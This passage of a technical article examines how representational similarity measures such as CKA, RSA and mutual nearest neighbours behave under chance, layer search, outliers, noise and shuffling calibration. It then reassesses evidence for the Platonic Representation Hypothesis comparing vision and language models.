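RSA usually correlates only the entries above the diagonal. The centered version, which Williams showed to be equal to linear CKA, includes the diagonal and has CKA's baseline. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, the average score of the usual version for unrelated representations stayed near zero at every width. In the same simulations, Procrustes similarity rose with width, while average CCA peaked when $d$ was close to $n$ and then declined.

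The baseline of mutual kNN, $k/(n-1)$, does not depend on width, because unrelated neighbour lists are random draws from the other inputs. It is about 0.01 for $k = 10$ and $n = 1{,}024$ inputs. A researcher can hold $k$ constant across a study, but not width, which depends on the model.

However, 0.01 is an average, and scores for single inputs vary widely. By chance alone, about 91% of inputs share none of their ten neighbours, 9% share one, and four inputs in a gallery of 1,024 share two or more. A few inputs with a score of 0.2 are therefore not evidence of shared structure.

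### Searching over layers

Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model corresponds to which layer of a vision model, so researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score, as Huh and colleagues did. If the networks have $L_A$ and $L_B$ layers, this gives $M = L_AL_B$ scores. Adding layers to the search can never lower the maximum and usually raises it.

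Let $\mu$ be the average score for unrelated layers, and suppose that the chance of exceeding it by $t$ is at most $e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$ for each pair. The chance that at least one of $M$ pairs does so is then at most

$$M\,e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2},$$

which drops below 1 only once $t$ exceeds $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln M}$. Gröger and colleagues integrate this bound and find that the expected maximum is at most $\mu + 3\sigma\sqrt{\ln M}$. The scores do not have to be independent. If they were independent and followed a normal curve, the best of 4 pairs would be about one standard deviation above the average, and the best of 16,384 pairs (two networks of 128 layers) about four. Neighbouring layers of a real network resemble each other, so the true increase is smaller.

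Whether taking the highest of many scores matters depends on $\sigma$, the standard deviation of chance scores. For mutual kNN with $k = 10$ and 1,024 inputs, $\sigma$ is about 0.001 if the inputs' scores are independent, so even 16,384 comparisons would raise the best chance score only from 0.010 to about 0.014. CKA has the additional problem that its baseline differs between layers, so a search for the highest value favours layers with a high participation ratio, and a deeper network has more of them.

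Choosing the best pair of layers separately for each input would be much worse, because single-input scores vary so much. With 1,000 independent pairs to choose from, an input whose representations are unrelated would almost certainly share at least two of its ten neighbours in at least one pair. A pointwise comparison should therefore use the same pair of layers for every input.

### Outliers and shifted groups

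An outlier that two networks share, like the jellyfish in the four-animal example, can push CKA close to 1. An outlier in only one of them can lower it. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) worked out how far CKA can fall. They took a centered representation $X$ and made a copy in which they shifted some inputs by a distance $c$ in the same direction.

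When $c$ is large, the shift swamps everything else in the copy's kernel matrix, which becomes roughly $c^2zz^\top$. Here $z$ is a centered list with one value for every input that moved and another for every input that did not. Let $\rho$ now stand for the fraction that moved and $m$ for their mean vector before the move. Linear CKA between the original and the copy then tends to

$$\frac{z^\top\tilde Kz}{\|z\|^2\,\|\tilde K\|_F} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|m\|^2}{\frac1n\sum_i\|x_i\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{p},$$

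where $p$ is the participation ratio of $X$. If just one input of average length moves, the middle factor is 1 and the limit is $\sqrt p/(n-1)$. For 10,000 inputs and a participation ratio of 50, that is 0.0007, even though 9,999 of the vectors are identical up to centering.

Davari and colleagues then tried this on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They moved the representations of all the images in one class in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and moved representations fell almost to zero, while a single linear classifier still labelled more than 90% of the images correctly in both versions. Moving the representation of one image out of 10,000 also lowered CKA, but only when the move was very large, so an ordinary outlier would lower the score less than the limit suggests.

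A network can be retrained to produce chosen CKA values between its layers while keeping its answers nearly the same. In one experiment, accuracy was 85.9% before retraining, 85.5% after all layers were made to look alike by CKA, and 85.4% after they were made to look different. The same method produced tables of CKA values that formed pictures of a Christmas tree and a goblin. In the network whose layers all looked alike, part of one class had moved far away from the other images, although the training objective did not specify such a shift.

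These networks were built to produce misleading CKA scores, and Davari and colleagues say that some of the shifts may not occur in many applications. But they also cite earlier work in which a few dominant images caused most of the similarity between the later layers of large networks, even though no one was trying to manipulate CKA.

PNKA has the same weakness. If one input's representation moves very far, the entry for that input dominates every other input's row, so every PNKA score falls. Someone who used low scores to identify the inputs that had changed would pick out all 10,000 when only one had. Checking for vectors of unusual length before computing PNKA is a simple precaution.

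Mutual kNN based on distances is far more robust. When a whole class moves, its members remain each other's neighbours, and only inputs with neighbours on the other side of the class border are affected. Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, found the same for kernels restricted to near neighbours. They compared two separated clouds of points with a copy with the clouds farther apart. CKA was low, while the neighbour-based scores settled at a higher value. As the moved-cluster example showed, this robustness can also hide changes a researcher cares about.

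### Directions with high variance

Because CKA weights directions by their variance, a strong shared direction can hide many weak ones that differ. Suppose each network has one direction with variance 20 and fifty with variance 1, and the two networks share only the first. With plenty of inputs, so that chance plays no part,

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{20^2}{20^2 + 50} = 0.89,$$

although the shared direction accounts for only 29% of the variance. Average PNKA, for normally distributed inputs, is about 0.66. Inputs near the middle of the shared direction have low PNKA scores, and CKA gives those inputs little weight because their rows are short. PNKA therefore has a milder version of the same problem, and its individual scores reveal which inputs depend on the shared direction.

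Mutual kNN would usually be much lower, because a typical input has hundreds of other inputs at a similar position along the shared direction, and the fifty unshared directions determine which of them are nearest.

Davari and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which removing low-variance directions hardly changed CKA, even when the removal made a classifier trained on the representation noticeably less accurate. A low-variance direction can still be useful because a later layer can amplify it with large weights.

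### Noise and duplicated features

Irrelevant activity makes networks look less alike than they are, whereas most of the effects described so far make them look more alike. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) tried to train networks to solve a task in new ways by penalising similarity to an earlier network. They realised that a network could avoid the penalty by reproducing the old solution and adding strong random activity in other dimensions.

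In one analysis, two networks contain the same $k$ dimensions of signal, and the second also has many noise dimensions. As the noise grows, the second network's kernel matrix approaches a multiple of the identity, because each input's noise is similar only to itself. CKA then falls to at most about $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. With 10 shared dimensions and 1,000 inputs, this bound is 0.1, even though a linear map could recover the entire first representation from the second.

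Qian and Pehlevan analyse a version of RSA that takes the uncentered cosine between tables of squared distances. Strong noise in the second network does not bring this score close to zero, although they write that it does. The noise makes all distances in that network nearly equal, and the cosine with a table of equal numbers is the mean of the first network's entries divided by their root mean square. For normally distributed signals in $k$ dimensions, this is $\sqrt{k/(k+2)}$, or 0.91 when $k = 10$. RSA based on a correlation does fall towards zero, because equal distances have no pattern to correlate with.

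Strong noise also distorts pointwise measures. Each row of the second kernel matrix then contains little besides its diagonal entry, so PNKA falls and an input's nearest neighbours become random. Running linear regression in both directions distinguishes the two situations. In this example, it predicts the clean network perfectly from the noisy one but fails to predict the noisy network from the clean one.

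Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained identical networks on data separately corrupted with noise and measured how well near neighbours in one network predicted near neighbours in the other. Agreement fell as the noise increased, and the lower score was correct because the networks had learned different things. Agreement was lowest when the training set was about the largest the network could fit, and networks that generalised better were not always more alike.

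Duplicating a feature can lower the score without adding any noise. If 50 neurons carry the same signal where one did before, the variance along that direction is 50 times as large. Take two networks with fifty independent features of equal variance, and give the second network 50 copies of the first feature. CKA drops from 1 to

$$\frac{50 + 49}{\sqrt{50}\,\sqrt{50^2 + 49}} = 0.28,$$

although the second network has gained and lost nothing that a linear readout could use. PNKA and mutual kNN change as well, because inputs that differ in the copied feature move apart. If every feature has the same number of copies, the representation only changes in scale and all three measures stay the same.

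### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Two photographs of a blue sky have similar pixels and will probably have similar activations in the first layers of almost any network, trained or not. Two networks can therefore represent the same inputs as similar without having learned anything. Cui, Kumar and colleagues demonstrated this in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* with two networks they scrambled by adding random noise to every weight. On 20 CIFAR-10 images, the CKA between the scrambled networks' first layers was 0.99, compared with only 0.95 between a trained network and a version of it fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.

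Part of the 0.99 may come from width, since 20 images are very few compared with the number of features in a convolutional layer. The explanation is still plausible, and it fits a result of Davari and colleagues, who found high CKA in the early layers of three networks with very different filters. One had learned to classify images, one had memorised random labels, and one was untrained.

Cui and colleagues remove the inputs' contribution by regression. They compute a kernel matrix $K_0$ from the raw inputs, find the multiple of it that best fits each network's kernel matrix, and subtract it:

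$$K' = K - \hat\alpha K_0, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}(K_0)_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}(K_0)_{ij}^2}.$$

The resulting matrix can have negative eigenvalues, which a kernel matrix cannot have, so these are set to zero and the matrix is rescaled before CKA is computed. The score fell to 0.43 for the two scrambled networks and to 0.72 for the trained pair, so the trained pair now scores higher, as expected.

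A larger test measured how often a network trained on ImageNet and one trained on CIFAR-10 scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. The correction raised this share, averaged over the network's blocks, from 24% to 50% for CKA and from 2% to 25% for RSA. Corrected CKA identified every trained pair in the third and fourth blocks, where ordinary CKA identified none. Neither identified any beyond the fourth block. The correction hardly helped predict which networks would have similar accuracy on corrupted images, raising the average rank correlation from 0.139 to 0.145.

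The regression assumes that input similarity adds to whatever the network contributes, which becomes less plausible with depth. It also needs a sensible $K_0$. For two image models, $K_0$ can be computed from pixels, but a picture and its caption have no raw inputs in common, so each would need a separate $K_0$. Inherited similarity is probably a smaller problem when comparing pictures with captions, because pictures with similar pixels do not usually have captions with similar spelling. Researchers also sometimes want to keep the inherited similarity. Cui and colleagues note that some neuroscience studies make comparisons partly to examine the structure of the inputs.

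Pointwise measures fully share this problem. Two sky photographs that are neighbours in pixel space are likely to be neighbours in both scrambled networks, and their rows in the two kernel matrices will be alike. Cui and colleagues corrected only CKA and RSA. For mutual kNN, a simple substitute for a correction would be to report a second baseline, the score of two untrained networks on the same inputs.

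### The choice of kernel and bandwidth

With a Gaussian kernel, the researcher also chooses a bandwidth $\sigma$, the distance over which similarity fades. A very wide kernel is the linear kernel in disguise. If $D_{ij}$ is the squared distance between two inputs and $\sigma$ is large, then

$$e^{-D_{ij}/2\sigma^2} \approx 1 - \frac{D_{ij}}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad H e^{-D/2\sigma^2} H \approx -\frac{HDH}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{\tilde K}{\sigma^2},$$

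where the exponential applies to each entry, centering removes the constant 1, and the last step is the identity behind Williams's equivalence between RSA and CKA. The factor $1/\sigma^2$ cancels in CKA. Islam and colleagues warn that someone who uses a Gaussian kernel without tuning its bandwidth may therefore get the weaknesses of linear CKA back.

With a very narrow kernel, every input is similar only to itself, so the kernel matrix approaches the identity and CKA approaches 1 for any two networks. This happens at larger bandwidths in high dimensions, because random points are all nearly the same distance apart. With a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance, a typical pair has a similarity of $e^{-12.5}$, or about 0.000004.

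Davari and colleagues compared two clouds of points in 1,000 dimensions with a copy in which one cloud had moved. Linear CKA and CKA with wider Gaussian kernels fell below 0.2, but CKA with a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance between points did not change. This apparent success is probably due to the narrow bandwidth, because in that many dimensions a kernel this narrow would also have given two unrelated clouds a score close to 1.

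Islam and colleagues avoid a fixed bandwidth by keeping only each input's $k$ nearest neighbours and scaling the weights so that each input's weights have the same sum. When they destroyed the correspondence between two point clouds, CKA with a Gaussian kernel rose with the number of dimensions, while their measure stayed fairly constant. On a benchmark of six tests, their measure ranked best for vision models, CKA ranked best for language models, and the neighbour-based measures did about equally well on graphs. No kernel seems to be best everywhere, so a study should report how its conclusion changes with the kernel. Mutual kNN has no bandwidth, but its score similarly depends on $k$ and on whether neighbours are chosen by distance or cosine similarity.

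### Leaving out the diagonal

If the diagonal causes the width baseline, the obvious remedy is to leave it out. Debiased CKA does this. Let $K^\circ$ and $L^\circ$ be the two uncentered kernel matrices with zeros on the diagonal. The sum of products in CKA's numerator is replaced by

$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(K^\circ L^\circ) + \frac{(\mathbf 1^\top K^\circ\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top L^\circ\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top K^\circ L^\circ\mathbf 1\right],$$

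and the two terms in the denominator change in the same way. The first term multiplies matching entries off the diagonal, and the other two do the work of centering without bringing the diagonal back. For unrelated networks the expression averages zero at any width, so debiased CKA can come out slightly negative.

Murphy and colleagues showed that ordinary CKA can be high without shared structure in brain data, where a recording may have thousands of measurements for a few hundred pictures. They compared two image networks with fMRI and MEG recordings of people who had seen the same pictures. Ordinary CKA stayed high when they replaced the recordings with random numbers. When they shuffled the recordings, so that each picture was paired with the response to another, CKA fell only slightly for fMRI and not at all for MEG. Debiased CKA was zero for random and shuffled data. With the correct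 order, it was slightly positive for fMRI and still about zero for MEG, so the high MEG scores did not reflect any detectable similarity in how the networks and brains responded to individual pictures.

One could correct PNKA in a similar way by leaving each input's own entry out of its row. Outliers, strong directions, inherited similarity and added noise also affect off-diagonal entries, so debiasing does not remove their effects. It also does not correct for a search over layers.

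### Permutation calibration, step by step

Murphy and colleagues used shuffling as a control. Gröger and colleagues turn it into a correction that works for any similarity measure, without a new derivation for each. To calibrate a single comparison:

1. Compute the score $s$ with the correct pairing of inputs.
2. Shuffle the rows of $Y$, so that each input in the first network is paired with a random input in the second, and compute the score again. Do this $B$ times, for instance 200.
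3. Put all $B + 1$ scores in order, including the real one, and find the value $\tau$ that cuts off the top 5%. With 200 shuffles, $\tau$ is the 191st of 201.
4. Compute the $p$-value, which is 1 plus the number of shuffled scores at least as high as $s$, divided by $B + 1$.
5. Rescale the score so that $\tau$ becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right).$$

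Shuffling preserves each representation's width, variances and outliers, and breaks only the link between the two representations. If there was no link to begin with, the real score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ordered list of real and shuffled scores, so it lands in the top 5% at most 5% of the time.

The rescaling in the last step is more than cosmetic. In the example of a common signal plus private noise, the raw score is about $(\rho^2 + r)/(1 + r)$ and the baseline about $r/(1 + r)$. If $\tau$ is close to the baseline,

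$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} \approx \frac{\rho^2/(1+r)}{1/(1+r)} = \rho^2,$$

which is the true value at any width. The raw scores of 0.37, 0.63 and 0.92 in the table all become 0.25. Subtracting the baseline without rescaling would have left 0.21, 0.13 and 0.03, and wide networks would have looked less alike than narrow ones.

When the reported score is the highest over many pairs of layers, the shuffling test has to repeat the search over pairs. For each shuffle, the test applies the same new order of the inputs to every layer of the second network, computes the scores for all pairs of layers, and keeps the maximum. It then compares the real maximum with 200 shuffled maxima. Shuffling each layer separately would destroy the resemblance between layers of the same network, so the shuffled maxima would not be comparable with the real one.

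Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum does not correct for the number of pairs compared. Two networks with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs, and about 51 of them would pass a 5% threshold by chance. Gröger and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the maximum still rises with network depth under this procedure.

The method takes little compute for most measures because a shuffle only reorders the rows and columns of an existing kernel matrix. On an old graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers for linear CKA and 52 for mutual kNN.

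Gröger and colleagues tested the calibration on artificial data where they knew whether the representations shared structure. They drew unrelated representations with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 neurons, using normal and heavier-tailed distributions. Raw CKA rose with the ratio of neurons to inputs, while calibrated scores stayed at zero and no more than 5% of comparisons were significant. When they added a shared signal, the detection rate rose quickly with its strength. When they added so much noise that the signal was undetectable, raw scores were still 0.4 to 0.6, while calibrated scores fell to nearly zero.

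The layer-search test compared artificial networks with 2 to 128 unrelated layers and eight neurons per input. The raw maximum increased with the number of layers, but the calibrated maximum did not. Calibrated CKA also closely matched debiased CKA, which is reassuring because the two corrections work quite differently. The threshold settled after about 50 shuffles, but the recommended minimum is 200.

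Testing each input with a pointwise measure takes many more shuffles. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible $p$-value is 1/201. A strict correction for 1,024 tests requires a $p$-value below 0.00005, which takes at least 20,479 shuffles. For mutual kNN, the chance distribution for unrelated representations is known exactly, and an input would need at least four shared neighbours out of ten to pass.

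### What shuffling cannot rule out

Calibration removes only the similarity that remains after the pairing is shuffled, so it cannot remove an effect that depends on the correct pairing. If both networks have the same extreme outlier, the correct pairing matches it with itself and a shuffle almost never does, so the calibrated CKA stays close to 1. Calibration also doesn't remove similarity inherited from the inputs, because only the correct pairing matches each photograph with itself.

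One check by Gröger and colleagues seems to contradict this. They fed the same random inputs to two unrelated random networks and found a calibrated CKA of zero. The result must depend on the dimensions they chose, because a random linear map with many more outputs than inputs nearly preserves all inner products. Two such maps would give almost identical kernel matrices, so the correct pairing would score higher than any shuffled one.

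More importantly, a score can beat the shuffled baseline even when the networks share only coarse structure, because a shuffled pairing represents no relationship between them. Suppose a gallery has ten categories with 100 inputs each. Both networks separate the categories well, but their arrangements within each category are unrelated. With $k = 10$, all of an input's neighbours belong to its own category, and two random lists of ten from the 99 other members share $10/99$ of their entries on average, or about 10%. After an ordinary shuffle the figure is $10/999$, or about 1%. The real score is ten times the baseline and would pass the test easily, although the networks share no structure finer than the ten categories. CKA would pass too, since the categories appear as the same blocks in both kernel matrices.

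A stricter test would shuffle inputs only within their categories, so that a picture of a dog is paired with the caption of another dog. In the example, the shuffled scores would then also average 10%, and the real score would no longer stand out. Gröger and colleagues recommend such restricted shuffles for inputs that come in groups, because an ordinary shuffle treats grouped inputs as if they were independent. They did not use restricted shuffles to separate broad agreement from fine agreement.

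Shuffling within categories requires someone to supply the categories, and the result depends on how broad they are. If "dog" is too broad, agreement about breeds will count as fine-grained when it might be just another layer of categories. If the categories are too narrow, there is little to shuffle, since a category with three members allows only six orders. A sensible compromise would be to repeat the test with increasingly narrow categories and report the point at which the real pairing stops scoring higher than the shuffled ones.

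## What remains of the evidence for convergence after correction

The main evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the comparison of vision and language models by Huh and colleagues. Layer width and the search for the best pair of layers could both have inflated the scores in that comparison.

### The original experiment

Huh and colleagues used language models of several sizes from three families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA. Their vision models were Transformers from five groups. One group was trained to classify labelled photographs from ImageNet-21K. The MAE models were trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, the DINOv2 models were trained on pictures without labels, and the CLIP models were trained to match pictures with captions. The fifth group was CLIP models trained further on ImageNet labels.

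The vision models processed 1,024 Wikipedia pictures, and the language models processed their captions. For each vision model, the researchers took the vector of the class token, a slot in which the Transformer gathers information about the whole picture. For each language model, they averaged the vectors of all the tokens in the caption. The vector of the last token alone gave no strong signal. They then computed mutual kNN with $k = 10$ for every pair of layers and kept the highest score.

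"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" measured language models' capability by how well they predict web text. Better language models had more neighbours in common with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Larger and better vision models also matched the language models more closely. CLIP models matched them most closely, as expected from their training on captions, and further training on ImageNet labels reduced the match. The language models that best matched DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

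The highest scores were only about 0.16, meaning that a picture and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and the maximum score of 1 is noise or a real difference. Part of it probably comes from the captions, which omit much of what a picture shows. When the researchers varied the length of captions for another set of pictures, longer captions gave higher scores.

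The idealised learners in their theoretical argument would agree on every distance. The argument assumes a world of discrete events in which each event has exactly one picture and one text. A network that learns which observations tend to occur together can then reach a solution in which

$$x_i \cdot x_j = \log\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)} + c ,$$

where $P(i,j)$ is the probability that events $i$ and $j$ occur close together in time and $c$ is a constant. The probabilities are the same for pictures and texts, so the two kernel matrices differ only by a constant. Centering removes the constant, and CKA equals 1. Real captions do not correspond one to one with pictures, so nobody should expect a perfect score. But if the theory describes what is happening, CKA should rise as models improve.

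### The trend after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same 1,024 pairs, 12 language models and 17 vision models, or 204 pairs of models. For each measure, they calibrated the highest score over all pairs of layers and correlated the raw and calibrated scores with the language models' capability ranking.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration | Pairs of models |
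|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 | 204 |
| CKA, Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 | 204 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 | 204 |
| Procrustes distance (as a similarity) | 0.89 | 0.39 | 48 |
| Mutual kNN, $k = 10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 | 204 |
| Mutual kNN, $k = 100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 | 204 |
| CKNNA, $k = 10$ | 0.87 | 0.87 | 204 |

The raw CKA trend, which looks as strong as the mutual kNN trend, therefore came largely from larger language models being wider and deeper. This result, the most important of the retest, removes most of the support CKA seemed to give the hypothesis.

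It is less clear how much of a trend remains. Gröger and colleagues write that calibrated CKA shows no systematic increase, but the correlation is still 0.45. The 204 pairs involve only 12 language models, each of which appears 17 times, so the correlation is much less certain than the number of pairs suggests. With debiased CKA, calibration lowers the correlation from 0.65 to −0.01, which suggests no trend at all. Debiasing removes the effect of width but not that of the layer search, and calibration then removes the rest. In simulations, debiased and calibrated CKA agreed closely, so the difference between −0.01 and 0.45 on real models is puzzling. The layer search may select different layers for the two versions.

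The Procrustes result is also narrower than the others, because calibrating Procrustes takes so much computation that Gröger and colleagues used only the four DINOv2 models. The choice of models matters. On those 48 pairs, calibration lowers the correlation for linear CKA (which they also list under its older name, the RV coefficient) from 0.92 to 0.31, compared with a drop from 0.86 to 0.45 on the larger set of models.

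The correlation for mutual kNN falls only from 0.85 to 0.84 after calibration because the measure's chance baseline is about 0.01 for every pair of models. Calibration therefore subtracts nearly the same amount from every score and rescales them all by nearly the same factor, which barely changes a correlation. The small drop confirms that width and depth did not produce the original trend, but it adds no evidence that the trend reflects fine detail.

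All 204 pairs of models scored significantly higher than their shuffled versions, on the global measures as well as the local ones. Most reached a $p$-value of about 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles. Vision and language models therefore share some global structure. But convergence requires them to share more of it as language models improve, and Gröger and colleagues found no clear evidence that they do.

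They found a similar pattern with 1,024 videos and their descriptions. Calibrated CKA showed no trend with language model size. Mutual kNN increased with language model size for the two largest versions of VideoMAE, a family of video models, but increased little for the smaller versions, presumably because they had not captured enough information to match the language models.

### Who is near, but not how near

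Gröger and colleagues conclude from these results that networks increasingly agree on which inputs are close, but not on how close they are. CKA and mutual kNN alone cannot establish this, because CKA also includes distant inputs. The direct evidence comes from CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel, which depends on the distances between close inputs. With a bandwidth of 0.1, the raw scores were near 1, but the calibrated scores were about zero, and most pairs of models scored no better than chance.

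This is a weak test, because any two networks score close to 1 with a very narrow kernel. If the vectors have length 1, as in the original experiment, even two vectors with a cosine of 0.9 have a kernel similarity of only $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005. The remaining variation comes from the few closest pairs of inputs, such as near-duplicates. The score could therefore miss that two networks agree quite well on the distances to most neighbours.

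But with wider kernels, the models did agree. At a bandwidth of 0.5, where the same two vectors have a similarity of 0.67, vision and language models agreed more than expected by chance. The calibrated scores first rose with the size of the language model, then levelled off and fell slightly for the largest. At bandwidths of 2 and 5, agreement was also significant but stayed flat as language model size increased. The evidence therefore supports the more modest conclusion that the models agree on distances, but that this agreement doesn't grow steadily with capability.

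### A global measure that ignores distances

You et al. replied in September 2026 that the retest, by comparing mutual kNN with CKA, had changed both the scope of the measure and what it compares. Their two-by-two grid separates these changes, using the overlap of minimum spanning trees as the measure that covers all inputs but ignores the sizes of distances.

One can build such a tree by listing all pairs of inputs from the closest to the most distant and going down the list. A pair becomes a link if its two inputs are not yet connected through earlier links, and otherwise one skips it. After $n-1$ links, every input is connected to every other. If $T_X$ and $T_Y$ are the sets of links for the two networks, the score is

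$$\frac{|T_X \cap T_Y|}{n-1}.$$

The measure counts a link as shared even if it is twice as long in one network as in the other. Its formal name, $H_0$ skeleton overlap, comes from topology, where $H_0$ describes how separate pieces merge as the permitted distance grows.

You et al. used the same 1,024 captioned pictures and the same numbers of language and vision models. After calibration, tree overlap was significant for all 204 model pairs and generally rose with the size of both kinds of model. Its rank correlation with mutual kNN across these pairs was 0.968. They conclude that networks converge on relations across the whole set of inputs, not just within neighbourhoods.

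The objection to the retest is correct, but the minimum spanning tree is a poor way to settle it because the tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. The tree must connect each input to the others by at least one link. If it left out the link to the input's nearest neighbour, swapping that link in for a longer one would make the tree shorter.

A link can be the nearest-neighbour link for at most two inputs, when each is the other's nearest neighbour. With 1,024 inputs, at least 512 of the tree's 1,023 links are therefore nearest-neighbour links, which mutual kNN already uses. The remaining links join small groups at their closest points, and many of these probably also connect an input to one of its ten nearest neighbours.

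In the four-animal example, both trees are entirely local, since every link joins an animal to its nearest neighbour. Network A's links join the dog to the wolf, the cat to the wolf and the jellyfish to the cat. The wolf is the cat's nearest neighbour in A, and the cat is the wolf's nearest neighbour in B. Links have no direction, so the trees share the link between cat and wolf even though mutual kNN with $k = 1$ is zero.

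In the moved-cluster example, the third of three tight clusters moves from beside the first to beside the second. Each tree has six links inside the clusters and two between them. The six inner links and the long link between the first two clusters stay the same, so tree overlap, a supposedly global score, is $7/8$, or 0.875, although the move lowers CKA to 0.25.

You et al. prove in an appendix that for any $k$, some set of inputs has a neighbour graph that splits into two unconnected parts, while the tree joins them. Their example has two groups of $k+1$ points on a line, separated by a wide gap. The tree has $2k+1$ links, and only one crosses the gap. With $k = 10$, the other 20 of the 21 links are ordinary neighbour links, so a network whose tree joined the groups at a different place would still have an overlap of 0.95.

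The proof shows that a tree can contain a link that neighbour lists miss, but not that such links affect the score much. You and colleagues accept that individual links may be short, and call the tree global because together its links connect every input. However, when they linked each input to its 30 nearest neighbours for another analysis of their data, those links also connected every input, in every layer they used. The tree can still contain links that the neighbour lists miss, but the separated groups used in the proof did not occur at that neighbourhood size.

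The correlation of 0.968 is therefore at least partly built in, since the two measures count many of the same relations. A more convincing test would remove every link between an input and one of its ten nearest neighbours in either network, then check whether the overlap of the remaining links still rises with capability. You et al. do not report such a test.

Increasing $k$ is a simpler way to change the scale without bringing in distances. Gröger and colleagues did this up to $k = 100$, about a tenth of the gallery. The correlation with capability was slightly lower, at 0.79, and the scores levelled off for the larger language models, even before calibration. This suggests that the improvement is concentrated among close neighbours, although $k = 100$ still leaves out most of the gallery. RSA with Spearman's correlation would cover every distance while using only their order, but neither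 team reports its trend for these models.

### Requiring the distances to match

The other half of the reply, which weights each shared neighbour or tree link by how well the two networks agree about its length, fares better. You and colleagues first divided all the distances in each network by that network's 90th percentile, so that overall scale would not matter. If the rescaled distances between inputs $i$ and $j$ are $\tilde D^X_{ij}$ and $\tilde D^Y_{ij}$, the weight is

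$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde D^X_{ij} - \log \tilde D^Y_{ij}|}{\tau}\right).$$

The parameter $\tau$ sets the strictness. It is unrelated to the calibration threshold, which the previous section also called $\tau$. When $\tau$ is very large, every weight is close to 1 and the measures reduce to their original forms. The table shows, as $\tau$ falls, how much of the original calibrated score remains and what share of the 204 model pairs remains significant.

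| $\tau$ | Weight if distances differ by 10% | Neighbour score left | Tree score left | Significant, neighbours | Significant, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.001 | almost 0 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 100% | 85.3% |
| 0.0001 | almost 0 | 0.08% | 0.23% | 89.7% | 40.2% |

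A moderate mismatch is enough to produce the fall to under 6%. Suppose the difference between the two logarithms follows an exponential distribution with mean $m$. The average weight is then $\tau/(\tau + m)$. With $m = 0.17$, which means that the distances typically differ by a little under a fifth, the formula gives 85%, 37% and 5.6% for the first three rows, very close to the neighbour scores. At smaller $\tau$, the formula's value falls about tenfold with every tenfold cut in $\tau$, as the score does.

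Whether a mismatch of that size is large depends on how much the distances to an input's neighbours vary. If they vary by only a fifth within one network, the two networks hardly agree on them at all, but if they vary by a factor of three, the agreement is good. Shuffling only the distances, while keeping the shared neighbours fixed, would test whether the distances agree better than chance. The usual test shuffles the inputs, which also destroys the shared neighbours. A pair of models can therefore stay significant at a strict setting just because it has many more shared neighbours than chance, even if their distances match no better than random ones.

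You et al. say that the scores must fall as $\tau$ falls, and that the better test is whether they still rise with model size. They computed rank correlations between size and score within each model family and averaged the correlations.

The average correlation between language model size and the neighbour score was 0.91 without weights, 0.74 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.38 at $\tau = 0.1$. This drop is good evidence for their view, because $\tau = 0.1$ is not an extreme requirement and many shared neighbours still contribute. For vision model size, however, the correlation was 0.76 without weights and still 0.71 at $\tau = 0.1$, and it fell to 0.36 only at the strictest setting. Larger vision models therefore agree more with language models on the distances to shared neighbours, at least to moderate precision.

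The results for the tree were similar, and the decline between the loosest and strictest settings was significant in all four comparisons. Each family contains only three to five models, so a single correlation can take few values, but the test accounted for this by going through every possible reassignment of sizes within the families. The scores fell in much the same way when cosine similarities replaced distances, when the reference distance was set at percentiles other than the 90th, and when distances were measured along an estimated curved surface. A separate test on 143 pairs of video and language models gave the same overall pattern.

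The neighbour and tree scores differ clearly only at the strictest settings, where 89.7% of the pairs are significant for neighbours and 40.2% for the tree. You et al. take this as a sign that scale matters once the distances have to match very closely. The difference may have more to do with the number of links. Even if two trees shared all 1,023 links, 0.23% of the full score would equal little more than two perfectly matching links. The neighbour measure has 10,240 neighbour slots, ten for each input, so its scores are less noisy. At $\tau = 0.0001$, a mismatch of one part in ten thousand also cuts a link's weight to 0.37. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis does not require a picture model and a text model to agree that precisely.

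### Shared geometry within one kind of input

Networks may still share distances or angles, even though the trend in global measures between pictures and captions is weak. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared 23 language models from five families on 1,456 words. For each word, they calculated the direction in a layer's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They then used debiased CKA to compare the tables of cosines between these directions.

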